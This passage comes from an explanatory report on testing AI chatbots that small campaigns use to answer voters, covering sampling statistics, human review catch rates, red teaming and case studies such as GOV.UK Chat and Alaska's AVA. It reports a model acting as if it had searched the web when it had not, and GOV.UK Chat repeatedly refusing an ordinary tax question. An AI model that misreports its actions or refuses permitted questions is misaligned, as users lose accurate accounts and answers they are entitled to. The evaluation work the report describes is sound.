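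Their method also remains valid however often the tester looks at the results, unlike the rule of three. Suppose the real failure rate is 1 per cent, and the campaign keeps making small changes that have no effect and running a new test of 300 questions after each one. Each test has about a 5 per cent chance of finding no failures. Over ten tests, the chance that at least one finds none is about 40 per cent, and a campaign that reports only that test will claim far too much. Li and colleagues acknowledge, however, that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm from a failure that is too rare to detect and could do unlimited harm.

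### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. A question that has produced only good answers may still have come close to producing a bad one. They therefore estimate, for each test question, the probability *p* that the model will give a particular kind of bad answer, and convert it to a score:

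*ψ* = −log(−log *p*).

A higher score means a riskier question. The researchers take the ten highest scores and look at what share *S* of all questions scores at least that high. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that log *S* should fall in a nearly straight line as the score rises:

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.

They fit this line to the ten points and extend it. To forecast the worst question among 90,000, they set *S* to 1/90,000, solve for the score, and convert it back into a probability.

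The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, and made forecasts across up to three orders of magnitude. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for events nobody had observed, but with that margin of error, a forecast of 1 per cent could correspond to a true value anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Such a forecast would be more useful to a developer deciding what to investigate than to a campaign deciding whether to launch.

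The method is also hard for a campaign to use. It requires either the model's probabilities, which a texting service doesn't reveal, or many answers to each question. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 answers per question. At that rate, the campaign's 300 questions would require at least 30,000 answers.

More seriously, the forecast can be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real messages marked as toxic in a public collection of chats, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One reason such forecasts fail is that real use may include a rare kind of message that the test lacks, and a line fitted to the ordinary messages can't predict how the model will respond to it.

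### When test questions do not resemble real ones

Every calculation in this section, including the upper limit, applies only to the kinds of message that the tester sampled. Suppose 2 per cent of voters write in Spanish, the test contains only English, and the assistant fails on 30 per cent of the Spanish messages. About 210 of the 35,000 conversations will go wrong, and even a million correct answers in English would not reveal these failures.

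Williams and colleagues measured how much realistic questions help predict a model's behaviour after release. They took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next response. In the 13 cases where the frequency of forbidden content changed by at least half, they correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12, compared with 7 using deliberately difficult prompts. Their estimates of how often misbehaviour would occur were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent private conversations and 2.44 with public ones from 2023 and 2024.

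Even with over a million real conversations, forecasts can be far off. One fault, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common after release as the researchers had predicted. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the real one, rather than to the questions. For GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

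The campaign's best available questions are recent messages from its own voters. Messages from before the primary will overrepresent some subjects and miss others. Once the assistant is answering a small first group of voters, their messages are a better sample than anything the staff collected earlier. But no sample will represent opponents, because they choose their questions after seeing how the assistant responds.

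### What a small campaign can show, and what it has to restrict

A campaign that tests 300 to 400 varied, realistic questions can support claims about common faults. It might find, for example, that about a tenth of answers lack a link, or that fatal errors on ordinary policy questions probably occur in less than 1 per cent of answers. It can't show that the assistant will never invent a promise or give a wrong polling place. If even one failure on a topic would be unacceptable, the campaign has to keep the model from answering questions on that topic.

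Restricting what the model answers also makes testing much easier. Suppose 7,000 of the 35,000 conversations include a question about voting. If the model answers these itself, and the campaign has checked 300 of its answers on voting and found no false information, up to 70 voters could still receive false information. If a guardrail instead detects questions about voting and sends a fixed message with a link to the official website, one person can check that message in a minute. The remaining risk comes from questions that the guardrail misses.

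If the filter catches all of 300 varied test questions, its miss rate is probably below 1 per cent, so at most about 70 questions will reach the model. If the model then answers all of 60 test questions on voting correctly, its own failure rate is probably below 5 per cent. Multiplying the two limits gives a combined limit of 0.05 per cent, or three or four misinformed voters. To show the same limit by testing the model alone, the campaign would need 6,000 answers without an error.

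This calculation is somewhat optimistic. Each limit has its own 5 per cent chance of being too low, and the questions that get past the guardrail will tend to be oddly worded ones, which the model is also more likely to get wrong. The 60 questions should therefore be oddly worded too, such as "moved last month, same place as before??", which never mentions voting.

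## Can staff check every output instead?

Campaigns often hear that a person should read everything the AI writes before it goes out, which is simpler advice than running a test. Higher Ground Labs' *Political Tech Landscape Report*, a guide to progressive campaign technology, recommends that human review be "integral to any process involving AI". Review works well for a handful of speeches, but reading thousands of messages takes more hours than a small campaign has, and reviewers still miss many of the errors.

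### The hours it takes

Suppose the campaign in the example also sends a fundraising text in 10,000 personalised versions. At 45 seconds each, reading them all would take one person 125 hours, or more than three full working weeks. Forty-five seconds isn't generous. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that people who had settled into the task took an average of 48 seconds to check a single number against a table, and a fundraising text may contain several things to check, such as a date, a policy and a link.

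Checking every output is harder in live conversation, because a reviewer who needs 45 seconds per answer can't keep a promise to reply within 30 seconds. The campaign could let voters wait longer, but it would still need enough staff for the busiest hour. If a mass text brings in 2,000 messages in an hour, reading the assistant's answers within that hour takes 25 people. Review before sending therefore can't replace testing for live conversation.

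Reviewing can also use up the time the software was supposed to save. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers in New York whose software drafted a reply to every patient message. They used 19.4 per cent of the drafts. About 80 per cent of the messages never received a reply, so those drafts only gave staff more to read. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations found that such drafts could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026).

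### How many bad messages get through

The catch rate is the share of bad outputs that a reviewer notices and stops. The rest go out:

remaining errors = failure rate × (1 − catch rate).

With a failure rate of 5 per cent and a catch rate of 70 per cent, that is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 per cent. Out of 10,000 messages, 500 are bad, the reviewer stops 350, and 150 reach voters. Other combinations give these numbers of bad messages sent:

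| | Catch rate 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate 5% | 350 | 250 | 150 | 50 |
| Failure rate 1% | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |

If testing helps the campaign cut the failure rate from 5 to 1 per cent, the same reviewer lets through 30 bad messages instead of 150. To get the same result from review alone, the reviewer would have to catch 94 per cent of bad messages instead of 70 per cent.

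The 70 per cent catch rate is an assumption, and few organisations know their own rate. Ali and colleagues use this formula in EnterpriseVal to estimate the losses from AI errors, so that any proposal to save time by shortening review includes the added risk. Their bank pilot did not measure the catch rate, but they plan to do so by planting errors in the drafts. They guess that it will be below 70 per cent for fluent drafts with citations, and that it will fall as the drafts get better.

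### How well people catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Beck and colleagues looked for it by having 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors with wrong digits and 77 per cent of those where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to apply a rule about which emissions counted, although the rules were printed on every screen. A campaign's errors differ in the same way. Most reviewers will notice a misspelt name, but a deadline that is right for postal registration and wrong for registration in person looks normal to somebody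 who doesn't know the rule.

There is more evidence from medicine, and the results vary widely. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures on how well people find errors in clinical documents. In one study, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors. In another, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4 per cent of omissions. Twelve radiologists had the easier task of looking for missing words, and individually found between 42 and 92 per cent of them.

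Some results are much better. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But in simulations that the review also covers, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which is longer than a campaign could spend on a text message.

Reviewers can also reject most bad drafts and still accept some. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared the drafts that clinicians used with the ones they discarded. An automated check found 0.69 errors per discarded draft and 0.27 per used draft. The clinicians may have corrected some of the errors in the used drafts before sending them.

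A wrong AI suggestion can make an expert drop a correct judgement. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), this happened in 38 of 560 assessments made with AI support, or about 7 per cent. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Those 560 assessments include ones in which the AI was right, so the share of wrong suggestions that misled an expert must be higher than 7 per cent.

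None of these people were reading campaign messages, so a campaign can't directly adopt any of the figures. But 70 per cent looks optimistic for errors that require knowledge of a rule.

### Rare errors are harder to catch

In Beck's experiment, four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. Somebody reading campaign texts with a failure rate of 1 per cent would see 99 good ones for every bad one. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and the longer they watch for it. Catch rates from experiments with many errors may therefore overstate the share of errors that staff would catch in a system that mostly works.

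Spending more time on each message helps, but with diminishing returns. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things. If finding an error that is present takes *κ* seconds on average, a reviewer who looks for *t* seconds finds it with probability

1 − e^(−*t*/*κ*).

If *κ* is 45 seconds, a reviewer who spends 45 seconds on each message catches 63 per cent of the errors, one who spends 90 seconds catches 86 per cent, and one who spends 135 seconds catches 95 per cent. Checking 10,000 messages at those speeds takes 125, 250 and 375 hours respectively. These catch rates are too optimistic for some errors, because the formula assumes that anyone who looks long enough will find them. A volunteer who doesn't know the registration rules might miss a wrong deadline even after looking at it for an hour.

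Reviewers who trust the system too much will spend less time checking its output. Lijo tested this on a language model that checked another model's drafts, each containing nine figures. When he told the reviewing model that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per draft than when he gave it the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of drafts rather than none. The experiment did not test people, but a volunteer who has heard the vendor promise 99 per cent accuracy might well skim too.

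### What raises the catch rate

Planting errors is the most useful measure, because the campaign also learns its catch rate. Somebody writes 50 faulty messages and mixes them with 1,000 real ones. If the reviewer stops 35 of the 50, the catch rate is 70 per cent, with a margin of about 13 points either way. The planted messages make errors more common, which should keep the reviewer more alert. Whoever plants them has to keep a list and remove any the reviewer misses, or they will go out to voters.

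Some of the planted messages should have something missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewing tools. The best tool found 71 errors, and together the tools found 93. The seven that none of them found were all deletions. Combining the tools helped because they missed different errors, and the same may be true of two human readers. If each reader independently catches 70 per cent, only 45 of the 500 bad messages get past both, though the reading takes 250 hours. In practice, both readers will probably tend to miss some of the same kinds of error, so more than 45 will get through.

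A checklist helps readers find errors they wouldn't think to look for. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists to judge AI answers about their own papers. Only one noticed invented citation details without help, but between five and eight did when they went through a list of error types (the paper's text and table differ on the number). The scientists always read the answers without the list first, so a second look may explain part of the improvement.

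The items on the list should be specific. Fox and colleagues found that LLM judges were close to guessing when they had to spot omissions in clinical notes. Results improved when the software first listed the facts that belonged in the note and then checked for each one, but this method still flagged only 36.9 per cent of the notes with an omission. People can easily use the same approach, since "Does the message include the postal ballot deadline?" is much easier to answer than "Is anything missing?"

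Showing the source beside each claim saves the reviewer a search, but it can create false confidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its citations in view. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But when a physician had been right at first and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the AI's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged which citations were supportive, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

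The reviewer should therefore see the exact passage, not just a link, and compare it with the claim word by word. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to verify, but can otherwise increase it. It also helps if people work out their own answer before they see the machine's. To check a polling date, for example, the reviewer could write down the date from the official calendar before opening the message.

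Who checks the output seems to matter more than whether they are paid extra. In Beck's experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did, but also rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. Participants who had to supply a correction with each rejection rejected fewer figures, including fewer wrong ones. A campaign can avoid that by letting reviewers flag a message with one click and having someone else rewrite it.

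The vigilance research also suggests short shifts, with reviewers swapping tasks before their attention fades. But giving them far fewer messages to read helps most.

### Give reviewers less to read

For bulk copy, staff can approve the parts instead of the finished messages. If the model writes 20 openings, 25 middle sections and 20 endings, ordinary software can combine them into 10,000 different texts, and staff have only 65 pieces to read. At five minutes each, enough to check every claim against its source, that takes about five and a half hours instead of 125. Staff should also read a few dozen finished texts, because two harmless pieces can contradict each other when combined. Review can then largely replace testing, since a person has read every sentence that voters will receive. If the model writes each version freely, the campaign also needs to test whether the failure rate is low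 enough for its reviewers to handle.

The assistant that answers voters can use approved text too, at least for election dates, where the campaign already needs a fixed message. A mistake in a fixed message reaches everyone who asks, so two people should separately check it against the official website, and do so again whenever the rules change.

Some questions are too difficult for the model and too varied for a fixed message, such as how a tax proposal would affect a voter's disabled son. The assistant can pass these to a person and tell the voter when to expect an answer. If 3 per cent of the 35,000 conversations need this and each takes four minutes, staff will need 70 hours, or a little over three hours a day for three weeks. A campaign without that much staff time should narrow the range of subjects, because failing to send a promised reply may annoy a voter more than a polite refusal.

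Staff can also read a random sample of replies after the assistant has sent them. Reading a hundred a day takes 75 minutes. Even if the reader notices only 70 per cent of bad replies, they have a 97 per cent chance on the first day of finding a fault that affects 5 per cent of replies. For a fault that affects one reply in a thousand, the chance is only 7 per cent in a day but 77 per cent over three weeks. Sampling comes too late for voters who have received a bad answer, but the campaign can search its records for similar replies and send corrections. The sample should include replies that an LLM judge has passed, because people tend to miss problems that the software has not flagged.

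### When review is enough

Careful review can replace testing for speeches, press releases and other drafts that staff edit one at a time. A campaign that produces ten such drafts a week can check them in five hours, at half an hour each. The work requires no technical skill, and a named person takes responsibility for every text. The failure rate matters less because the reviewer has time to check each claim, and staff will soon notice if a model makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

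Evidence from hospitals suggests that this kind of review works fairly well, depending on who does it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* examined 50 AI drafts and found one fabrication, a list of procedures that nobody had performed. Six physicians each worked from that draft. Five removed the false list, and the least experienced left it in. A campaign should therefore give the review to someone who knows the candidate's record well rather than to the newest volunteer, and that person should open every source the draft cites.

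## Who does the testing, and how long does it take?

Testing needs people who know the subject, and it tends to take longer than planned. The British government opened GOV.UK Chat to all users of its app 32 months after building the first prototype. Alaska's courts planned three months for a much narrower assistant, but it took well over a year. A campaign that buys a finished product has less to do, but testing it with 300 questions, red teaming and a retest would still take roughly 200 hours.

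### How GOV.UK Chat grew

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, built the prototype in July 2023. A minister told Parliament that a team of civil servants was developing the assistant entirely within GDS (Lloyd of Effra, 2025, *Electronic Government*). Anthropic also gave general advice and engineering support, according to GDS's official record of the system, *DSIT*.

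The first team included data scientists, software developers, designers, user researchers, a product manager and a delivery manager. Others joined for particular tasks. Tax officials scored answers about tax, and content designers, who write the government's guidance, supplied reference answers for comparison. Legal advisers helped design the guardrails, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) took part in red teaming.

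GDS planned its first experiment in five phases of about two weeks each and decided after each one what to do next, as it explains in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Larger pilots followed:

| Stage | Users | What GDS learned |
|---|---|---|
| Three internal phases, 2023 | Government staff | Colleagues found some ways to break the system, and experts scored its answers |
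| Fourth phase, 2023 | About a dozen | Results were good enough to continue |
| Fifth phase, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | Nearly 70% of survey respondents found the answers useful, but accuracy was too low |
| Website pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | Users asked 23,838 questions, and some got no answer because of how they had phrased them |
| App test, 2025 | 641 | Users asked 2,670 questions in four weeks |
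| Unannounced release, 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 in seven weeks | Performance matched the app test |
| Announced launch, 14 May 2026 | Open to all signed-in app users | Testing continues on real conversations |

After a pilot with more than 10,000 people, GDS ran a smaller test, capped at 2,000. By then it had moved the assistant from the website to an app and replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, so the earlier results came from a somewhat different system. If a campaign's vendor changes the model in September, the campaign should also go back to a small group, even if its assistant has been talking to voters since July.

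The fifth phase also showed that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. An accuracy score would not have revealed this. Voters may likewise dismiss the risk of errors when they use a candidate's assistant, particularly when they ask about the candidate's own positions.

### Six criteria and 1,084 scored answers

In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS lists the six criteria by which it judged the system:

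- groundedness: the answer follows the retrieved government content strictly
- relevance and answer rate: the assistant addresses the question, and handles questions outside its scope correctly
- factual accuracy: every fact matches a GOV.UK source
- factual completeness: the answer contains all the necessary details
- reliability: performance and answers are consistent
- reputational safety: the assistant avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content that would damage trust in the government

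Each change to the system had to improve at least one of these criteria without making any other worse. This is demanding because the criteria conflict. For example, a stricter guardrail improves safety but lowers the answer rate.

GDS combined automatic scoring, including LLM judges, with human review. According to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), staff reviewed 419 conversations from the website pilot and scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand. GDS doesn't say how long this took. If each pair took two minutes, the scoring alone would take one person about 36 hours, and having a second person score every pair would double the total staff time.

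Scoring was one of six research methods in that pilot. GDS also watched 99 people attempt five timed tasks each, analysed 576 survey responses, and asked 15 people to keep a diary for a week, alongside 30 hours of video interviews and observation. A campaign can leave most of this out, because much of it tested whether people wanted such an assistant and could use it easily, which a vendor with many customers should already know.

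GDS avoids fixes aimed at a single question because GOV.UK Chat draws on so many pages that every improvement has to work across all subjects. This lesson applies less to a campaign with 20 position papers, which can reasonably fix a bad answer about rent by adding a paragraph about rent.

### What "90 per cent accurate" meant

GDS raised its accuracy score from 76 per cent, its earliest benchmark, to 90 per cent, which it credits to its data scientists and better models. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. Those that failed often did so because they answered only part of the question. The share of answers that contained something false is therefore presumably lower than the remaining 10 per cent, but GDS hasn't published it.

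The score also leaves out questions that got no answer. In the website pilot, the assistant sometimes failed to answer because the user had phrased the question unclearly. GDS then let it ask for clarification, and it now answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If 90 per cent of those answers are accurate, about 79 per cent of questions within its scope get an accurate answer. A vendor could advertise any of these three figures, so a campaign should ask how the vendor calculated the one it quotes.

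During the two pilots, people made 508 attempts to trick the assistant into giving inappropriate or harmful answers, and GDS reports that its guardrails stopped all of them. This is a good result, but GDS doesn't explain how it identified the attempts. If it counted only the attempts its guardrails detected, the total would leave out any they missed. According to the official record, both AISI and a separate security check found the system resilient but could not guarantee that every attempt would fail.

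### After the opening

GDS released the assistant in March 2026 without announcing it, which limited the number of users while the team watched how it behaved. By the official launch seven weeks later, it had handled more than 15,000 questions, GDS reported in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users by the full integration, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. Full integration could therefore have multiplied the audience by about 70, but GDS took that step only after seven weeks of ordinary use.

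Outsiders still found weaknesses. In *Government launches AI chatbot*, a writer for the consumer organisation Which? describes asking the assistant how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. It refused to answer several times, even after she followed its advice to rephrase. It did better on tax for landlords, giving the main allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline. But it did not explain that landlords must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses, and it left out new reporting rules for those earning more than £50,000. It described the new rules in detail when she asked about them directly, but a landlord who had never heard of them would not have known to ask.

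Which? also points out that users who rely on a wrong answer still owe the tax and may have to pay a penalty. Similarly, a voter bears the loss if the campaign's assistant misinforms them about a deadline.

GDS still called the assistant experimental in August 2026. The assistant now shows new users three screens about its purpose, its mistakes and how to check for them, and how their data is used. In *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), GDS reports that users had found the assistant more capable than they expected a government chatbot to be, and that the designers tried not to overstate what it could do.

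### Alaska's three-month project

The Alaska Virtual Assistant, or AVA, answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. Its circumstances are much closer to a campaign's, because a small public body wanted an assistant for one subject and an outside company, LawDroid, built it on another developer's model. The US National Center for State Courts provided an initial grant and a consultant, Aubrie Souza. She told NBC News, in *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026), that the project should have taken three months. By then it had taken well over a year and three months, which she said was because of the checking needed to get it right.

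Court staff and their advisers did much of that checking. They put each test question to AVA, recorded the answer and judged how accurate and clear it was, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. LawDroid then adjusted the assistant, and the team tested again. Thomson Reuters reported during the testing that the team also compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for accuracy and tone.

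Fabrication was a problem with every model the team tried. They had designed AVA to use only the court's own material, but when they asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although Alaska has no law school. Checking the source documents would not have revealed the error because they didn't mention a law school, so someone who knew Alaska had to read the answer.

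Other faults only became clear when people tried the assistant. Early versions offered condolences, but test users complained that everyone in their lives was already telling them how sorry they were, so the team removed the sympathy. A rater checking the answers against a list of legal facts would probably have passed them.

The courts also limited what AVA would do. Stacey Marz, who heads the court system's administration, had wanted it to work like the courts' family law helpline, where people describe their situation to staff and get guidance. She told NBC News that the team was not confident a chatbot could do this, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. The version that opened in January 2026 explains procedures, identifies forms and links to the court's web pages, but does not tell people what to do in their case. The Alaska Court System's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*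 about AVA advise users to check every answer against the linked pages.

Marz said AVA had to be 100 per cent accurate, because a family that acts on a wrong answer could suffer serious harm. No test can establish that a system will always be accurate, but the narrower assistant at least gives users a way to notice mistakes, and it makes fewer kinds of statement that somebody has to check.

### Were 16 questions enough?

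NBC News and the podcast's website both report that the team began with 91 test questions. The published list, the long version of Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026), has only 89, and two of them appear twice, so it contains 87 different questions. A shorter list followed, with 15 questions according to the podcast's website but 16 according to NBC News and the short version of *AVA Test Questions*.

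Jeannie Sato, who directs the courts' services for people without lawyers, told NBC News that the long test took too much time to run and evaluate. The team chose some questions that AVA had got wrong, some that were complicated, and some basic ones that people would probably ask often. That is a sensible way to choose a few questions. But the short list dropped a good deal:

| Subject | In the long list | In the short list |
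|---|---|---|
| Finding legal help | "Should I get a lawyer?" | Nothing |
| Requests outside AVA's role | "Can you represent me?" | Nothing |
| Danger to the user | "My husband hits me." | Nothing |
| Fishing permits, a common asset in Alaska | Several questions | Nothing |
| Order of payments | One question about creditors | Two similar questions, about bills and creditors |

The question about violence matters most. AVA can't help with a protective order, but it should direct the person to someone who can. A later change to its instructions might stop it from doing so, and testing with the short list would not detect that. Neither list includes "Where do I get legal help?", the question that produced the invented law school, although a repeat test should look for faults that have appeared before.

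The 16 questions were a reasonable quick check after each change, but they would have been far too few as the only evidence for a launch, since 16 correct answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 17 per cent. Court Leader's Advantage describes several rounds with the long list before the team shortened it, so the team probably based the launch on more than the 16. Neither account gives the scores.

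The number of rounds explains the team's difficulty. If each question takes ten minutes to ask, record and check, one round of 91 questions takes about 15 hours, which is manageable, but ten rounds take about 150 hours. Ten rounds of 16 questions take about 27 hours. The team could have compromised by running the long list before launch and after each change of model. At other times, it could have run the short list plus ten questions drawn at random from the long list each time, which would have given it some chance of finding faults that the short list didn't cover.

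Running the queries cost very little. LawDroid's founder, Tom Martin, told NBC News that 20 queries cost about 11 cents under one setup. At that price, a round of all 91 questions would cost about 50 cents.

### Testing capacity elsewhere

Hospitals provide some of the best figures on how many organisations test the AI they buy. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 65 per cent used predictive models, mostly supplied by the company that provides their electronic records. Of the hospitals that used them, 61 per cent had checked the models' accuracy on local data and 44 per cent had checked them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test, as were those that had developed their own models.

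These models mainly predict things such as a patient's risk of getting worse. They are easier to test than a chatbot because the hospital eventually learns what happened to the patient and can compare that with the prediction. When a chatbot writes a paragraph about bus fares, someone has to check whether it was right. About three in five hospitals reported doing the easier test, and the share of small organisations that test a chatbot properly is probably lower, though the survey can't show that.

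Local governments have had little chance to gain experience. NBC News cites a Deloitte report in which fewer than 6 per cent of local government practitioners were prioritising AI as a way to deliver services.

Figures for staff hours are harder to find than percentages. GDS reports the number of users and answers, and Alaska's courts report the number of months, but neither reports staff time, so anyone planning a test has to estimate the hours for each part of the work and add them up.

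### A budget for the invented campaign

In the illustrative budget below, all figures except the number of questions and answers are assumptions that a campaign should replace after timing its first 20 answers.

| Task | Hours | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the use, write the rubric and set the pass mark | 8 | Policy lead, lawyer, campaign manager |
| Write 300 questions with notes, at 5 minutes each | 25 | Field organiser, policy lead |
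| Practise scoring on 50 other answers and revise the rubric | 5 | Two raters |
| Collect 900 answers, mostly through the vendor's software | 6 | Technical person |
| Score 900 answers, two raters at 2 minutes each | 60 | Field organiser, trained volunteer |
| Red teaming, four people for 8 hours | 32 | Lawyer, technical person, two outsiders |
| Settle about 72 disagreements, at 5 minutes each | 6 | Policy lead |
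| Fix documents and instructions | 20 | Technical person, policy lead |
| Retest with 100 questions, half of them new, three times each | 26 | The two raters, policy lead |
| Read 300 real conversations during the first stages of release | 15 | The two raters |
| **Total** | **203** | |

Writing questions, scoring and red teaming take 117 of the 203 hours. A plan that includes only those three would leave no time to fix faults or check whether the fixes worked, which seems to be where Alaska's schedule went wrong too.

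The policy lead, who knows what the candidate has promised, spends about 30 hours on the test. The lawyer spends ten, mostly trying to get the assistant to make false statements about voting and fundraising. The field organiser, who has heard how voters talk, writes many of the questions and scores the answers. The test takes about 69 hours in total, or 17 a week for four weeks, in a season when a field organiser has no spare hours. A second volunteer could take over some of the scoring, but only if they know the candidate's positions well.

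The technical person needs about 26 hours and doesn't have to be a programmer. Someone comfortable with spreadsheets can send questions through the vendor's test screen, sort the answers and record each change. The two outsiders can be someone new to the campaign's documents and a trustworthy supporter of the opponent.

At $30 an hour, staff time for the whole test would cost about $6,100, less than half the price of Shamaine Daniels's two-question poll. It would cost more if the lawyer charges normal rates. Running the model for 900 short answers would cost around $5 at the price Martin gave for AVA, though a vendor may charge more per message.

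An LLM judge could reduce the time people spend scoring. Suppose 60 of the 300 questions are about voting. Two people would still score the 180 answers to those questions, a random sample of 200 others, and about 40 more that the judge flags. That would take 28 hours instead of 60, but someone also has to write the judge's instructions and compare its scores with the raters', so the saving is less than 32 hours.

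The work fits into four weeks if nothing goes badly wrong. The first week is for rules and questions, the second for scoring and red teaming, the third for fixes and the retest, and the fourth for a staged release. Defend Our Courts had five weeks to prepare before texting Wisconsin's voters, so it could barely have fitted in such a test and would have had no time to repeat a failed one.

### Opening the assistant in stages

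A campaign controls how many voters use its assistant by controlling how many texts it sends. Judging by the figures from Wisconsin and Vector, about one text in a hundred leads to a conversation, so the campaign has to text about 10,000 people to get 100 conversations. Staff can read all 100 in five hours, at three minutes each. If they find no fatal error, the campaign sends 50,000 texts, and staff read a random 200 of the roughly 500 conversations that result. After that, the campaign can text everyone while staff continue to read a sample of conversations each day.

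The campaign should draw the first 10,000 people at random from the whole list. If it starts with loyal supporters, it will see few hostile messages and learn little about how the assistant handles them. GDS's app test may have had a similar weakness. Its 641 users took part through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying unfinished apps, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than the average citizen.

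Each stage needs its own pass mark, such as "one wrong deadline and we replace all voting answers", and a day or two without new texts so that staff can finish reading before the next group starts writing. Governments can run longer stages. Singapore's government was still beta testing a chatbot for official information in August 2026, as CNA reported in *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026).

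President Trump launched America.gov, the US government's AI assistant, on 29 September 2026. On its first day in public, users asked about the 2020 presidential election, and it contradicted the president by answering, correctly, that official assessments had found no fraud on a scale that changed the result. The next day it declined to discuss past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*. It was unclear whether anybody had changed its settings. A campaign also has an interest in learning privately where its assistant will contradict the candidate, which may show that the candidate is wrong.

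CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* also found a serious mistake with only 37 questions. The chatbot gave the wrong recommendation on vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B all three times the reporter asked. It relied on the most recent official page, but a federal court had paused the policy on that page and restored the earlier one. The reporter knew about the ruling, but a tester who compared the answer only with the newest government page would have marked it as correct. A lawyer may therefore find more mistakes in ten hours than a volunteer would in a hundred.

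### A version for two people

A campaign with two staff can't spend 200 hours on testing, but it can spend about 39 if it first gives the assistant much less to do. Questions about voting, the opponent or anything unrelated to the election get a fixed message. The model answers only questions on four or five policies that the candidate has described in writing.

The two people spend 2 hours on rules and a pass mark, and 5 hours writing 60 questions. Sending each question twice from a phone takes another 2 hours. Both score all 120 answers, which takes 8 hours in total, then discuss their disagreements for about half an hour. With no third person to decide, they count an answer as a failure if either still thinks it is one. They each spend 4 hours trying to make the assistant fail. Fixes take 6 hours, and retesting 30 questions takes 4. Reading the first 50 real conversations takes about 3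 more hours.

The short test provides much less certainty. If it finds no faults, it supports an upper limit of 5 per cent on the fault rate, compared with 1 per cent for the long test. A fault that affects one question in a hundred has a 45 per cent chance of appearing in the short test and a 95 per cent chance in the long one. With only 12 to 15 questions on each policy, the campaign also can't tell whether the assistant is worse on housing than on transport.

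It also loses independence, because the same two people write the documents, the questions and the scores. If they misunderstand the candidate's tax plan, the mistake will appear in all three. An hour with somebody from outside would help more than another 30 questions from the staff. The cheapest way to get an outside view is to ask two friends to text the assistant for an evening without telling them what it can do.

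If the campaign cannot spare even 39 hours, it should not let voters use the assistant. It can instead use the same model to draft replies to voters' most common questions, check each draft once, and send the approved text.

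## Can a small organisation rely on someone else's tests?

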